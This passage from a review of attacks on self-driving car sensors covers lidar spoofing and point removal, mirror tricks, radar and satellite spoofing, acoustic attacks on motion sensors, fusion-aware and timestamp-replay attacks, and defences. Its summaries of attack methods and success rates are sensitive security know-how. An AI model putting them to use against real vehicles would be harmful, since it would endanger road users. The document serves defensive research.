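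Pulse fingerprinting makes removal harder. The lidar sends two pulses with a varying gap between them and accepts an echo only if it has the same gap. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested the constant stream on three lidars with this feature. The stream removed at most about 20% of the points on two of them, but it removed all the points in the targeted area on the third, apparently because that model's check was less strict.

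A denser stream of pulses is more likely to contain two with the right gap, but it overheats the attacker's laser and weakens each pulse. The researchers therefore fired densely only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide, which gave the laser time to cool. In the laboratory, this removed 96% of the points on one of the two resistant lidars and 100% on the other.

Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, not to stop attackers. A longer fingerprint would be harder to match but would need more pulses. Sato and colleagues point out that the extra laser energy could harm people's eyes, and that using power for authentication shortens the lidar's range.

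### A lidar passing at 60 km/h

In earlier attacks on moving lidars, the lidar had travelled at 5 km/h at most. Sato's team, from Keio University and the University of California, Irvine, had a person drive a car with a lidar on its roof along a private test road at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane, with the attack device 10 metres behind them. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device.

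Aiming is difficult at that distance, since an error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 metres off target. The device used an infrared camera to find the lidar, whose laser light shows up brightly in the image, and a motor to keep the attack laser pointed at it. An ordinary camera with a detection model failed to find the lidar even at 10 metres.

The team made four runs at each speed. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian under attack at 60 km/h and without an attack. Every successful attack is counted as a missed pedestrian.

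| Distance to the pedestrian | No fingerprinting: attack | No fingerprinting: normal | Fingerprinting: attack | Fingerprinting: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

The attack on the lidar without fingerprinting is convincing. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers more than 8 metres in half a second of reaction time and then needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop, so it can't stop in time if the pedestrian first appears at 20 metres.

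The result for the fingerprinting lidar is weaker than the headline figure of 100% suggests. At 20 to 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian as often without the attack as with it. Sato and colleagues explain that their device sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses and so didn't fire. The attack clearly worked at longer distances, but these runs don't show that it could keep a pedestrian hidden until the car was too close to stop.

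The researchers also injected a fake wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The car used an older lidar with a fixed firing sequence. The wall contained about 1,000 points when it was 20 to 30 metres away. Randomising the lidar's firing times would have prevented the attack.

### The slower test with a car driving itself

The 60 km/h runs had a human driver, so they couldn't show how an automated car would react. To test that, the team used a small electric vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle had the same older type of lidar used in the fake wall test.

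In the removal test, the vehicle drove at up to 5 km/h towards an inflatable model of an SUV. It stopped 7 metres short without the attack, but drove into the model with it. In the injection test, the vehicle drove at up to 15 km/h, stopped in front of a nonexistent wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

This is closed-loop evidence, but the speeds were low, the lidar lacked the newer protections, and the vehicle detected obstacles from lidar points alone. Sato and colleagues expect the same outcome at higher speeds, which they couldn't test at their facility.

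The cost would deter some attackers. In a presentation of the study, Sato and colleagues said the device cost about $2,300 and the laboratory equipment about $10,000, plus a lot of engineering work. Before publication, they informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies developing automated driving. One carmaker asked for more time to investigate.

Besides stronger randomisation and fingerprinting, the study recommends checking whether the lidar is still working properly. A removal attack leaves a region of randomly scattered points, which software should be able to recognise. Choosing how the car should respond is harder, because it can slow down, but stopping abruptly on a fast road creates a new danger.

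### False walls and wrong positions

Lidar also helps cars and robots work out where they are. Scan-matching software shifts and turns the latest point cloud until it fits a stored map or earlier scans. On a street with long, plain walls on both sides, the software can use the walls to work out the car's sideways position, but they help little in working out how far along the street it is. For that, the software depends on a few other features, such as a building at the end of the road.

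Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, turned this weakness into a score. (SLAM stands for simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a robot builds a map while finding its place in it.) They add up the contributions of all the points in a matrix:

H = Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ

Jᵢ describes how much the mismatch at point i changes when the estimated position shifts or turns. The eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue is the direction in which the scan constrains the position least. The points that constrain the position in that direction matter most. If they lie close together, one laser can disturb them all, since the best equipment can alter nearly every point across about 80 degrees. Open places with few structures therefore score as vulnerable, while streets surrounded by buildings score as fairly safe. An operator can use the score to find the parts of a route that need more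 sensors.

The researchers then attacked a ground vehicle outdoors from up to 50 metres away. They tested three positioning algorithms:

| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing points | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Injecting points | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

The often-quoted error of more than 4.2 metres for all three algorithms applies only to removal. Even the smallest error in the table would matter, because a car may touch the lane line after drifting 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a highway. Injection had looked stronger in simulation, but the real device could add points to only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 scanning layers.

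The test conditions helped the attacker. The team limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, which left fewer landmarks, and estimated the vehicle's position from lidar alone, although most self-driving cars also use motion sensors and satellite positioning.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, made the attack much less dependent on the surroundings. It replaced the stationary, curved fake wall with a flat or corner-shaped one that moves towards and away from the lidar. The flat surfaces pull the position estimate in a consistent direction, and the movement adds a new error with each scan. The wall can't move too fast, because scan matching discards pairs of points that lie too far apart. In simulations on a university campus, the moving wall caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for the stationary one.

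In a real indoor test, the success rate was nearly 100% for three algorithms, two of which combine lidar with motion sensors. The researchers recorded the attacked sensor data and ran each algorithm on it 100 times with different random starting values, so the success rate doesn't represent 100 separate physical attacks. The lidar was again an older model, and the researchers expect the attack to be less effective on newer ones.

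### Motion sensors as a check on the lidar

*D-SLAMSpoof* also proposes a defence, ISD-SLAM, which needs no additional hardware. A car's motion sensors and wheel encoders measure its movement without using laser light, so false points don't affect them. The defence compares their estimate with the lidar's:

D = w₁ · E_direction + w₂ · E_speed

The two errors measure how far the estimates differ in direction and speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each one counts. When D exceeds a threshold, the system discards the lidar position and continues by dead reckoning, adding up its own measured movements. It restarts scan matching when the attack ends.

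In simulation, the system detected 97% of the attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that choosing good weights is still difficult on an unknown route. Dead reckoning also becomes less accurate over time, so it is more useful during a short attack than a long one.

A slower attack may be harder to catch. Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *WIP* ("work in progress"), studied the scan matching used in Autoware, which divides the stored map into small cubes and describes the points in each one by a normal distribution. It ignores any new point that has no occupied cube nearby, so a fake wall in the middle of the road has no effect. The attack therefore starts with points on a real wall or pole and gradually moves them. Each position estimate starts from the previous one, so small errors build up and can persist after the attack stops.

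The researchers simulated a car waiting at a traffic light in four settings. With lidar matching alone, the largest errors averaged between 8.7 and 23.9 metres. After Autoware combined the result with motion-sensor and speed data, errors of 7.0 to 12.3 metres remained. Adding these data reduced the error most in the city scene, from 23.9 to 7.1 metres, and hardly at all on a rural road with two poles.

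They also let the simulated car drive. A position error of 4.9 metres made it turn right too early and enter the opposite lane (the map was for left-hand traffic). During a left turn, an error of 6.4 metres took it onto the sidewalk, where it detected guardrails and plants and stopped. In both cases, it failed to stop at a traffic light because its estimated position was already past the line.

This study was done entirely in simulation, and nobody has yet shown that a real laser can move a false wall this precisely beside a car in traffic. ISD-SLAM hasn't been tested against this attack either. It checks for clear differences in speed and direction, so a wall that moves slowly enough might stay below its threshold. Tanaka and colleagues suggest splitting each scan into parts and matching them separately. The parts with false points should then give a different position from the rest. They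 haven't tested this, and it would take the car's computer more time.

### Mirrors and radio interference

An attacker can also deceive a lidar without sending it any signal. If a mirror deflects the laser beam onto another object, the echo returns by the same route, and the lidar calculates the distance as if the beam had gone straight:

d_measured = d_lidar–mirror + d_mirror–object

If a mirror is 6 metres away and reflects an object 4 metres from it, the lidar registers the object as 10 metres away, behind the mirror. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting shouldn't help, because the echo comes from the lidar's own pulse.

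Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested this with flat mirrors that cost about $60 in total. In one test, they placed a mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 metres from a parked car. The cone vanished from the point cloud at every angle they tried. The mirror reflected the beams towards the ground, so Autoware classified the area as free road instead of detecting a gap in the data.

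In another test, Autoware was driving an electric car towards an intersection at 8 km/h. The mirrors produced a false object in the car's path, and the car stopped in every successful attack. Larger mirrors made the object more convincing. Autoware labelled it "unknown" when the mirror arrangement was smallest, and as a car with 74% confidence when it was largest. The angle of the mirrors determined whether the car stopped early or braked sharply in the middle of the turn.

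This test is stronger than most because a real car drove itself and reacted to the false points. The attack needs little equipment and no knowledge of the software. But the attacker has to place the mirrors at the right positions and angles, and the false object appears only over a certain range of distances. People and cameras can also see the mirrors, which leaves open how a car would respond when its lidar and cameras disagree.

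Yahia and colleagues mounted a thermal camera on the car as a possible defence. The mirror hiding the cone showed up as a cool rectangle against the warm road, and the false car had no heat signature of its own. Hot weather can reduce these contrasts, and thermal cameras usually lack the resolution to detect a small mirror far away.

Attackers can also target lidar with radio waves. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that strong electromagnetic interference can enter a lidar's electronics, including the circuit that receives the laser echoes and the parts that steer the beam. In tests on five commercial lidars, the interference disturbed, added and removed points, and even switched a unit off. Fingerprinting the laser pulses doesn't stop interference that enters behind the optics, so defences also need better shielding and checks on the electronics. The interference weakens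 with distance, so the attack is more likely to work close to the car.

### Radar: false, shifted and hidden objects

Most car radars send out chirps, radio waves whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further, so the difference between the two reveals the distance:

d = c · f / (2S)

f is the difference in frequency and S is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises. The radar sends many chirps in a row. If an object is moving, its echo arrives at a slightly different point in the wave cycle each time, and the radar uses this change to calculate the object's speed. It uses several receiving antennas to find the object's direction.

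An attacker who transmits a matching chirp slightly early or late can make a false object appear nearer or farther away. Changing the wave slightly from one chirp to the next gives the object an apparent speed. The object's distance has to change at a rate that matches this speed, because a car that seems to approach at 100 km/h but never gets closer would look implausible to the tracking software. With a single transmitter, the false object also appears in the same direction as the attacker.

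*MadRadar* (Hunt and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can add a false object, shift a real one or hide it without knowing the radar's settings in advance. The attacker's equipment first receives the radar's chirps and estimates their characteristics. The researchers confirmed the attacks with a physical prototype based on programmable radio equipment, which showed that the signals can deceive a radar receiver in real time. This test was less realistic than the lidar tests in which a vehicle drove itself.

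A radar can make the attack harder by changing its chirps unpredictably, so that the attacker's estimate is soon out of date. This works like timing randomisation in a lidar and has a similar weakness, because an attacker who only wants to drown out the echoes can transmit noise across the whole frequency band. The radar may detect the noise and report that it can't measure reliably, but it still can't detect the objects whose echoes are drowned out.

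### Satellite positioning: taking over the receiver

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. For satellite i, it measures an apparent distance:

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c · b

Here x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The three coordinates of x and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites. The signal travels only one way, so a timing error of 10 nanoseconds changes the apparent distance by 3 metres, twice as much as in a lidar.

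Satellite positioning signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, and the format of the civilian ones is public. Jamming them takes little skill, but the receiver then reports that it has lost its position. Spoofing can go unnoticed if the attacker takes over the receiver slowly. The false signals initially match the genuine ones, so the calculated position doesn't change. The attacker makes them slightly stronger until the receiver follows them, then gradually alters their timing. If the attacker controls the timing to within a few nanoseconds, the false position can be accurate to about a metre.

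The best-known demonstration took place on a yacht in the Mediterranean in 2013. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) describes how false signals led the crew to correct a deviation that didn't exist, which took the ship off course. The attackers had permission and were on board. Deceiving a car's GPS receiver from outside the car is harder, because the attacker needs to know the car's position and movement accurately enough to match the genuine signals. Buildings also reflect and block signals in ways that are difficult to imitate.

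Phones carry the same kind of receiver and may be easier to mislead if the owner has no other reason to doubt the map. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* (2018), Zeng and colleagues chose false positions that fitted the local road layout, so the navigation instructions seemed plausible. In a driving simulator, 95% of participants followed them to the wrong destination. A phone agent that orders a ride using a false position could also send the driver to the wrong place. Phones also use Wi-Fi and mobile networks to find their position, which can reveal a large error but may miss a small one.

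Genuine satellite signals arrive from different parts of the sky, so a receiver with several antennas can detect false ones by checking whether they all come from the same direction. It can also watch for unusual signal strength. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo system has offered an authentication service that lets suitable receivers verify that navigation data came from a Galileo satellite. This stops an attacker from passing off invented data as genuine, but the attacker can still change the measured distances by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay.

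A false satellite position doesn't automatically become the car's position. In the Autoware system that Tanaka and colleagues examined, satellite positioning supplies a first estimate, which lidar matching then refines. How much protection this gives depends on the way a car combines its sensors.

### Motion sensors: sound at close range

An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the phone or car accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the chip measures how far it has moved. A gyroscope measures rotation with a small vibrating structure. Neither sensor is meant to react to sound, but each has a resonant frequency at which even a weak vibration makes its moving part swing strongly.

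The chip measures this movement at fixed intervals, so a fast vibration can produce a slow false signal. If a sensor takes 100 readings a second, a vibration of 5,001 cycles per second produces the same readings as one of 1 cycle per second. The system may then register a slow back-and-forth movement that isn't happening.

Small errors can grow quickly because the system adds up acceleration to get speed, and speed to get position. A constant false acceleration of 0.1 m/s², about a hundredth of gravity, produces a position error of 5 metres after 10 seconds (½ · 0.1 · 10²). Such an error would also undermine a defence that uses motion sensors to check the lidar.

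In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models. Sound could distort the readings of 75% of them, and the researchers could control the output of 65% to some degree. They also steered a toy car by playing sound to the phone that controlled it.

These attacks remain short-range because sound pressure halves each time the distance doubles, and the housing of a phone or car absorbs part of what remains. The resonant frequency also differs between models and even between individual chips, so the attacker has to find it first. A loudspeaker next to a phone on a table is therefore a much more realistic threat than one at the roadside aimed at a sensor deep inside a passing car.

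Radio interference can affect the connection between a sensor and the computer that reads it. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* (2023), Jang and colleagues corrupted the data travelling from a drone's motion sensor to its flight controller, although the sensor still measured correctly. The attack must get enough energy into the electronics, so distance and shielding limit it.

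Foam around the chip can absorb sound, and a filter can remove fast vibrations before the chip takes its readings. Taking readings at slightly irregular intervals prevents a steady tone from registering as steady movement. A car can also check the result against the rotation of its wheels, since the same sound is unlikely to disturb both in matching ways.

### How the channels compare

| Attack | Distance | Precision | Knowledge needed | Most realistic test |
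|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, removing lidar points | Up to 110 m | Hides a pedestrian or a car | Type of lidar; rough scan timing if it uses fingerprinting | Detection at 60 km/h; automated vehicle at 5 km/h |
| Laser, injecting lidar points | Up to 110 m | Fake wall at a chosen place | Exact firing sequence | Points injected at 60 km/h; automated vehicle at 15 km/h |
| Laser, shifting the lidar position | Up to 50 m | Errors of several metres | Route and type of lidar | Outdoor ground vehicle, lidar-only positioning |
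| Mirror | A few metres from the car's path | Position follows from the geometry | Route and rough sensor height | Automated car at 8 km/h |
| Radio interference with lidar | Close range | Low to moderate | Type of lidar | Five commercial lidars, some tests in motion |
| Radar signal | Depends on transmitter power | Chosen distance and speed | Chirp settings, which the attacker can measure | Physical prototype |
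| Satellite signal | Depends on transmitter power | About a metre at best | Receiver's position and movement | Yacht at sea, attackers on board |
| Sound, motion sensors | Usually very close | Low to moderate | Resonant frequency of the chip | Individual sensors, phones and small devices |

Laser attacks have the strongest evidence at long range, but they need the most elaborate aiming, and replacing old lidars would stop several of them. Mirror attacks need the least equipment and knowledge, and they get past the protections built into newer lidars. This makes them a more plausible threat than their simplicity suggests, at least at low speed.

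None of the lidar tests used a self-driving car travelling at road speed. The automated vehicles in the tests relied on lidar points to decide whether to stop, whereas a robotaxi also has cameras and radar covering the same stretch of road.

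## Does combining several sensors protect the car?

A laser that erases a pedestrian from a robotaxi's lidar data leaves her in the camera images and radar readings. If the car combines all three well, it should still brake for her. To prevent that, the attacker would have to fool at least one more kind of sensor at the same time, usually with separate equipment.

How much combining sensors protects the car depends on what the car does when they disagree. Engineers combine sensors mainly to make up for each one's weaknesses, such as a camera's poor images in the dark. A method of combining them that handles those weaknesses well may still rely on a forged signal.

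### Voting

In the simplest method, the car makes a separate decision from each sensor's data about whether there is an obstacle ahead, and goes with the majority. Suppose the camera, lidar and radar each miss an obstacle 1% of the time, independently of one another. A two-out-of-three vote fails only if at least two of them miss it:

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

If the camera, radar and lidar each miss 1% of obstacles independently, and the car requires two of the three to detect an obstacle, it misses about 3 obstacles in 10,000. If an attacker erases an obstacle from the lidar data, the car misses it whenever the camera or the radar also does, which happens about 2% of the time (1 − 0.99²). The attack makes a miss nearly 70 times as likely, but the car still detects the obstacle 98% of the time. If the attacker hides the obstacle from two sensors, the car always misses it.

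In practice, the sensors' errors are not fully independent. Fog, for example, impairs both cameras and lidar, so an attacker could wait for bad weather to make the attack easier.

The voting rule also determines which attacks are easy. If the car brakes whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool all three to hide something, but can stop the car with a single forged echo. If it brakes only when all three detect an obstacle, fooling one sensor is enough to hide something, but forcing the car to stop means fooling all three. A car with just a camera and a lidar can't form a majority when they disagree, so its designers have to decide whether it's worse to miss a real obstacle or brake for a fake one.

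Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a design that extends voting to decisions without a yes-or-no answer. Three subsystems may propose three slightly different paths, leaving no majority. In Mobileye's design, a primary subsystem proposes a path and a guardian subsystem checks whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects the path, the car uses one from a third subsystem, the fallback. Mobileye reasons that at least two of the three must fail before the car makes a wrong decision.

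Voting between sensors does little for road signs, because only the camera can read the number on one. Mobileye points to maps that it builds from data sent in by many cars, which can give a car reason to doubt a sign that wasn't there before. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude from their review of 121 papers that an attack on sign recognition leads to a traffic violation only if the car has no map data that contradicts the false reading. But a day-old map can't be used to tell a forged sign from a speed limit that road workers put up this morning. Mobileye also describes how the system should work rather than reporting a test under attack.

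### Fusion that leans on one sensor

Many systems weigh their sensors instead of counting votes. To estimate its position, a car can average the satellite and lidar positions and give more weight to the one with the smaller expected error:

x = w · x_satellite + (1 − w) · x_lidar, where w = σ²_lidar / (σ²_lidar + σ²_satellite)

σ is the typical error of each source. If it is 0.1 metres for lidar and 1 metre for satellite positioning, the satellite position gets a weight of about 1%, and a false shift of 2 metres moves the estimate by only 2 centimetres. On a road with few landmarks, the lidar's typical error might also rise to 1 metre. The satellite position then gets half the weight, and the same false shift moves the estimate by a full metre.

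An attacker can wait until the satellite signal can override more reliable sources, then spoof it. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by another team that did this and sent a vehicle off the road, even though the vehicle's positioning combined several sensors.

Object detection often relies on learned fusion, in which a neural network works out during training how much to use each input. As a simplified example, suppose training has produced this rule:

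score = 0.8 · lidar + 0.2 · camera

The system reports a cyclist if the score exceeds 0.5. If an attacker hides her from the camera, so that the camera's confidence is 0.1 and the lidar's is 0.9, the score is 0.74 and the car detects her. If the attacker hides her from the lidar instead, the score is 0.26 and the car misses her, although the camera image shows her clearly.

Several real systems show a similar imbalance, although their networks don't contain one fixed weight per sensor. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined EagerMOT, which tracks objects using camera and lidar detections. Random errors of around 100 pixels in the camera detections had little effect on tracking, while errors of around half a metre in the lidar detections made it much worse. Tracking with lidar alone came within 8.5% of tracking with both. Two other tracking systems they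 analysed also depended mainly on lidar.

The system relies more on lidar because it needs to locate objects in three dimensions. Lidar measures their positions directly, while a single camera has to infer them. This reliance also makes lidar an obvious target for an attacker.

### How an error reaches the brakes

Zhang and colleagues built a graph for each attack to trace how an error travels from a sensor to the car's movement. Its nodes represent the attack, the errors inside the system and the physical result, such as braking or a collision. Each arrow has a condition that must be met for the error to pass on. For example, an error passes through fusion only if the manipulated data outweigh the rest.

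Each error also has ratings for properties such as its precision, its continuity (how reliably it persists from one frame to the next) and its distance from the car. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium continuity rating. Object tracking can raise the rating to high because it bridges short gaps. An arrow leading to hard braking or a collision requires an error close to the car.

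An attacker can use a laser to hide a vehicle from the car's lidar. If sensor fusion then follows the lidar, the planner treats the road as clear and the car hits the vehicle. If fusion keeps the camera's detection of the vehicle, the attack fails.

Fifteen security researchers each checked a graph for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated their graph correct or largely correct on each of six criteria, but only 53% approved of how it handled uncertainty. The graphs are useful for finding what an attack depends on, but not for estimating how often it would work.

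The review identifies several obstacles for attackers:

- **Precision.** Weather, lighting and sensor noise change how a forged signal arrives, and the attacker rarely knows the car's exact sensors or software. One published attack distorts lidar data by spoofing satellite positions, but its calculations use the victim's own lidar scan, which an outsider probably couldn't obtain.
- **Persistence.** Trackers and filters tolerate an occasional missed object, so a hiding attack has to keep working. In one earlier study, sustaining a false prediction for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.
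- **Closeness.** A nearby object fills more of the camera image and returns more laser points, which makes it harder to fake or hide. One attack removed objects from lidar data at 5 metres on certain equipment but became less effective at shorter distances. Yet close objects are the ones that force a car to brake hard.

Tracking and prediction can help an attacker get around the last obstacle, as with the ghost vehicle that starts at medium range.

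Zhang and colleagues showed related effects using recorded driving data. They switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use, so the system had no forecast for that car. In another test, an error of less than a metre in the self-driving car's estimate of its own position made another vehicle appear to be about to accelerate towards it. The researchers introduced these errors directly into the software, so the tests show how errors spread but not whether a sticker or laser could cause them on the road.

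Complete driving systems can also stop attacks that succeed against a chain of research models. Baidu's Apollo uses its neural prediction model only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It also makes no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack relies on the car wrongly predicting that a parked vehicle will pull out, but Apollo wouldn't make a prediction for that vehicle.

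Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the review had been tested against sensor fusion, so the success rates of the other 55 may not apply to a car that combines sensors. But researchers have also tried few attacks designed to defeat fusion, so the small number of reported failures doesn't prove that it works.

Attackers need to find out which sensor dominates and sustain the error long enough to matter. Defenders can look for irregularities that imprecise attacks leave and use more caution where a small error would be dangerous, such as in turns across oncoming traffic.

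### Attacks that account for fusion

An attacker can exploit what a second sensor can't check. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. If forged lidar data make a car 30 metres away appear to be 15 metres away along the camera's line of sight, the false position still lines up with the car in the image, so the two sensors appear to agree. Researchers call this a frustum attack, after the widening region of space behind each box in a camera image. It manipulates only the lidar data, and simply checking whether the two detections overlap won't expose it.

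A single physical object can also fool two sensors. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack using an object shaped so that both the camera and the lidar failed to detect it. The attacker doesn't need to synchronise two signals, because the object reflects ordinary light and laser pulses at the same time.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) studies a more elaborate attack that would make a false object appear in both the camera and lidar data. An infrared projector would produce the image of a car or pedestrian for the camera, and electromagnetic interference or a laser would add matching points to the lidar data. The attacker would need a line of sight to the car and an estimate of how its camera and lidar are aligned. They would also have to get both signals into the same fusion cycle, which lasts about a tenth of a second, and keep adjusting the projection as the car moved.

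The researchers edited recorded data from 400 scenes in KITTI, a public driving dataset, and built no hardware. They inserted an image and a matching cluster of lidar points 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car. The system reported the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for false cars and 83% for false pedestrians.

This figure is weak evidence of how well fusion resists a real attack. The inserted objects came from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, and a working detector should report a realistic cluster of points as a car. The detection model was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues run on lidar data alone. Khan and Hasan describe a system that attaches camera information to the lidar points before detection, but they report no test in which they forged only one sensor's data, so it is unclear how much the false camera image contributed. The study makes a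 plausible case that fusion can't reject a forgery that matches perfectly across both sensors' data, but nobody has shown that an attacker at the roadside could produce one.

*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars. The attack manipulated sensor input in 41 of them and targeted fusion itself in only 6. Sixteen of the papers proposed fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack. The review shares two of its three authors with the study of the false objects, so its warning about coordinated attacks isn't independent support for that study. Its count does match the gap that Zhang and colleagues found in a different set of papers.

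### An attacker inside the vehicle

An attacker with access to the vehicle's internal network can change or delay sensor data on its way to the computer, without having to forge light or radio waves. They might gain that access through a flaw in the entertainment system, a malicious update or a device plugged into the diagnostic port, or through the supply chain before the car is sold.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, by Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, describes DejaVu, an attack that delays sensor data. The car's computer matches each camera image with the lidar scan that has the closest timestamp. If an attacker gives an old scan a new timestamp, the computer combines it with a current image. All the measurements are genuine, so they contain no odd pattern of light or points to detect. When two cars approach each other at a combined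 speed of 100 km/h, a delay of a tenth of a second puts the oncoming car almost 3 metres from its true position.

The researchers tested two detection models and one tracking model on recorded data. The table gives their scores for cars, out of 100:

| Delay | MVXNet (detection) | BEVFusion (detection) | MMF-JDT (tracking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| Camera, one frame | 84.1 | 82.2 | 72.4 |
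| Lidar, one frame | 9.7 | 30.5 | 80.9 |
| Both, one frame | 9.7 | 9.6 | 81.9 |
| Camera, three frames | 84.0 | 82.2 | 22.1 |
| Lidar, three frames | 1.9 | 30.5 | 81.3 |

Delaying the lidar data by one frame cut MVXNet's score by 88.5%. The score counts a detection as wrong if it is too far from the car's true position, and delayed lidar data show cars where they used to be. The drop is still dangerous, but some of it would come from cars detected in the wrong place rather than missed.

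BEVFusion's results are harder to interpret. Its score was the same whether the lidar data was delayed by one frame or five, although the other cars would have moved farther in five frames. Shahriar and colleagues don't explain why.

The tracking model depended more on the camera. A three-frame camera delay cut its accuracy by 73%, while lidar delays had almost no effect. Delaying both streams equally also did little harm, which suggests that the timing mismatch between them caused most of the damage. An attacker therefore has to know which sensor matters for which task, and each part of a car's software may have a different weak point.

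When the attack was run in a simulator with Autoware, delayed lidar scans caused the car to fail to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed, and in a third, its position estimate drifted until the car struck a curb. The car had three lidars, and its only camera was for traffic lights, so the simulation doesn't test whether a camera covering the road would have prevented the crashes.

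Shahriar and colleagues haven't tried the attack on a physical vehicle, where irregular network delays would make the timing harder to control. Authenticated timestamps and message counters could stop an attacker from passing off old scans as new. These measures are less useful if the attacker controls the sensor, because the sensor could then sign false data as genuine.

Hallyburton and colleagues examined that case, assuming that someone had hidden malicious code or circuitry in one sensor. The code or circuitry could alter that sensor's data but had no access to the car's other systems. A compromised camera had little effect on safety, because the car relied on lidar for positions. A compromised lidar could cause emergency braking or collisions in simulations with Apollo.

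The malicious code had very little information, not even the lidar's position on the car, so it estimated the sensor's height from the ground points. It could change the measured distances but not the directions, and it had to keep the number and timing of the data packets plausible. The attacks added a false object, removed a real one, moved one along the camera's line of sight, or replayed earlier scans forwards or backwards. The code's small detection model was unreliable, but by waiting for a suitable moment, the code picked a real object as its target at least 90% of the time.

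### Checking whether the data fit together

A consistency check tests whether the data used in the fused estimate are compatible, and it can raise an alarm even if the estimate looks normal.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested two defenses that compare sensors. A monitor that checks for disagreement between camera and lidar reduced the success of false-object attacks to below 20%. A second design, which tracks objects separately for each sensor and combines only the finished tracks, reduced dangerous incidents to below 5% across all their attacks. Keeping the tracks separate prevents a false lidar object from influencing the camera's result before the comparison. The tests used simulators and recorded data, so they don't show how often these defenses would raise false alarms over months of driving.

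Checks over time look for physically impossible movements. A vehicle that shifts by 10 metres between two scans a tenth of a second apart, for example, would have to be travelling at 360 km/h. Zhang and colleagues consider these checks well suited to catching real attacks, because forged objects tend to flicker or jump. Replayed lidar scans are harder to catch because everything in them moves realistically. Shahriar and colleagues point out that a check on an object's path alone would accept them, so the car also has to verify that the data are recent. It could compare the data with its current wheel rotation and acceleration, which will not match an old view of the road.

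A car can also check its sensor data against reports from nearby vehicles. A laser aimed at one car's lidar probably won't affect the car behind it, which could report that the road ahead is clear. Such reports could expose even an attack that fools all of one car's sensors. They help only if another equipped vehicle is close enough and both have a fast, reliable connection. The car also has to trust the messages it receives, and an attacker could use this new input channel to report false objects.

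| Check | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Between sensors | False or missing objects in one sensor | Forgeries on which the sensors agree |
| Over time | Objects that flicker, jump or move impossibly | Slow, smooth changes and replayed data |
| Between vehicles | Attacks aimed at a single car | Needs other vehicles that are present and honest |

These checks complement one another, but none of them determines how the car should respond. Shahriar and colleagues suggest slowing down and leaving more space when confidence is low. That is sensible on most roads, but if the car stops completely at every alarm, an attacker can stop it by triggering one.

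### What camera-only cars give up

A car without lidar or radar is immune to forged laser pulses and radar chirps. It has fewer input channels, and its maker doesn't have to decide which kind of sensor to rely on when they disagree. But it also lacks an independent measurement that could contradict a manipulated image.

How much the extra sensors protect the car depends on what the attacker wants to fake. In the graphs by Zhang and colleagues, printed patterns that create, hide or displace an obstacle affect the car's planning only if it relies on cameras alone. If the car also has lidar, the lidar should still register a van that the pattern hides, or an empty road where the pattern creates an obstacle. Lidar makes much less difference for road signs and traffic lights, because the car still has to read those with its cameras.

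In the voting example, an attacker who hides an obstacle from the camera raises the chance of a miss to 2%. A car that depends on that camera alone will miss the obstacle every time. Overlapping cameras can reduce this risk, particularly if the attacker's pattern works only from a narrow angle. But they all measure light, and if they feed the same detection model, one pattern may hide the obstacle from several of them.

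Camera-only cars can still use maps, checks over time and reports from other vehicles. They can also compare distances estimated from images with their own movement between frames, although this is less direct than measuring distance with a laser.

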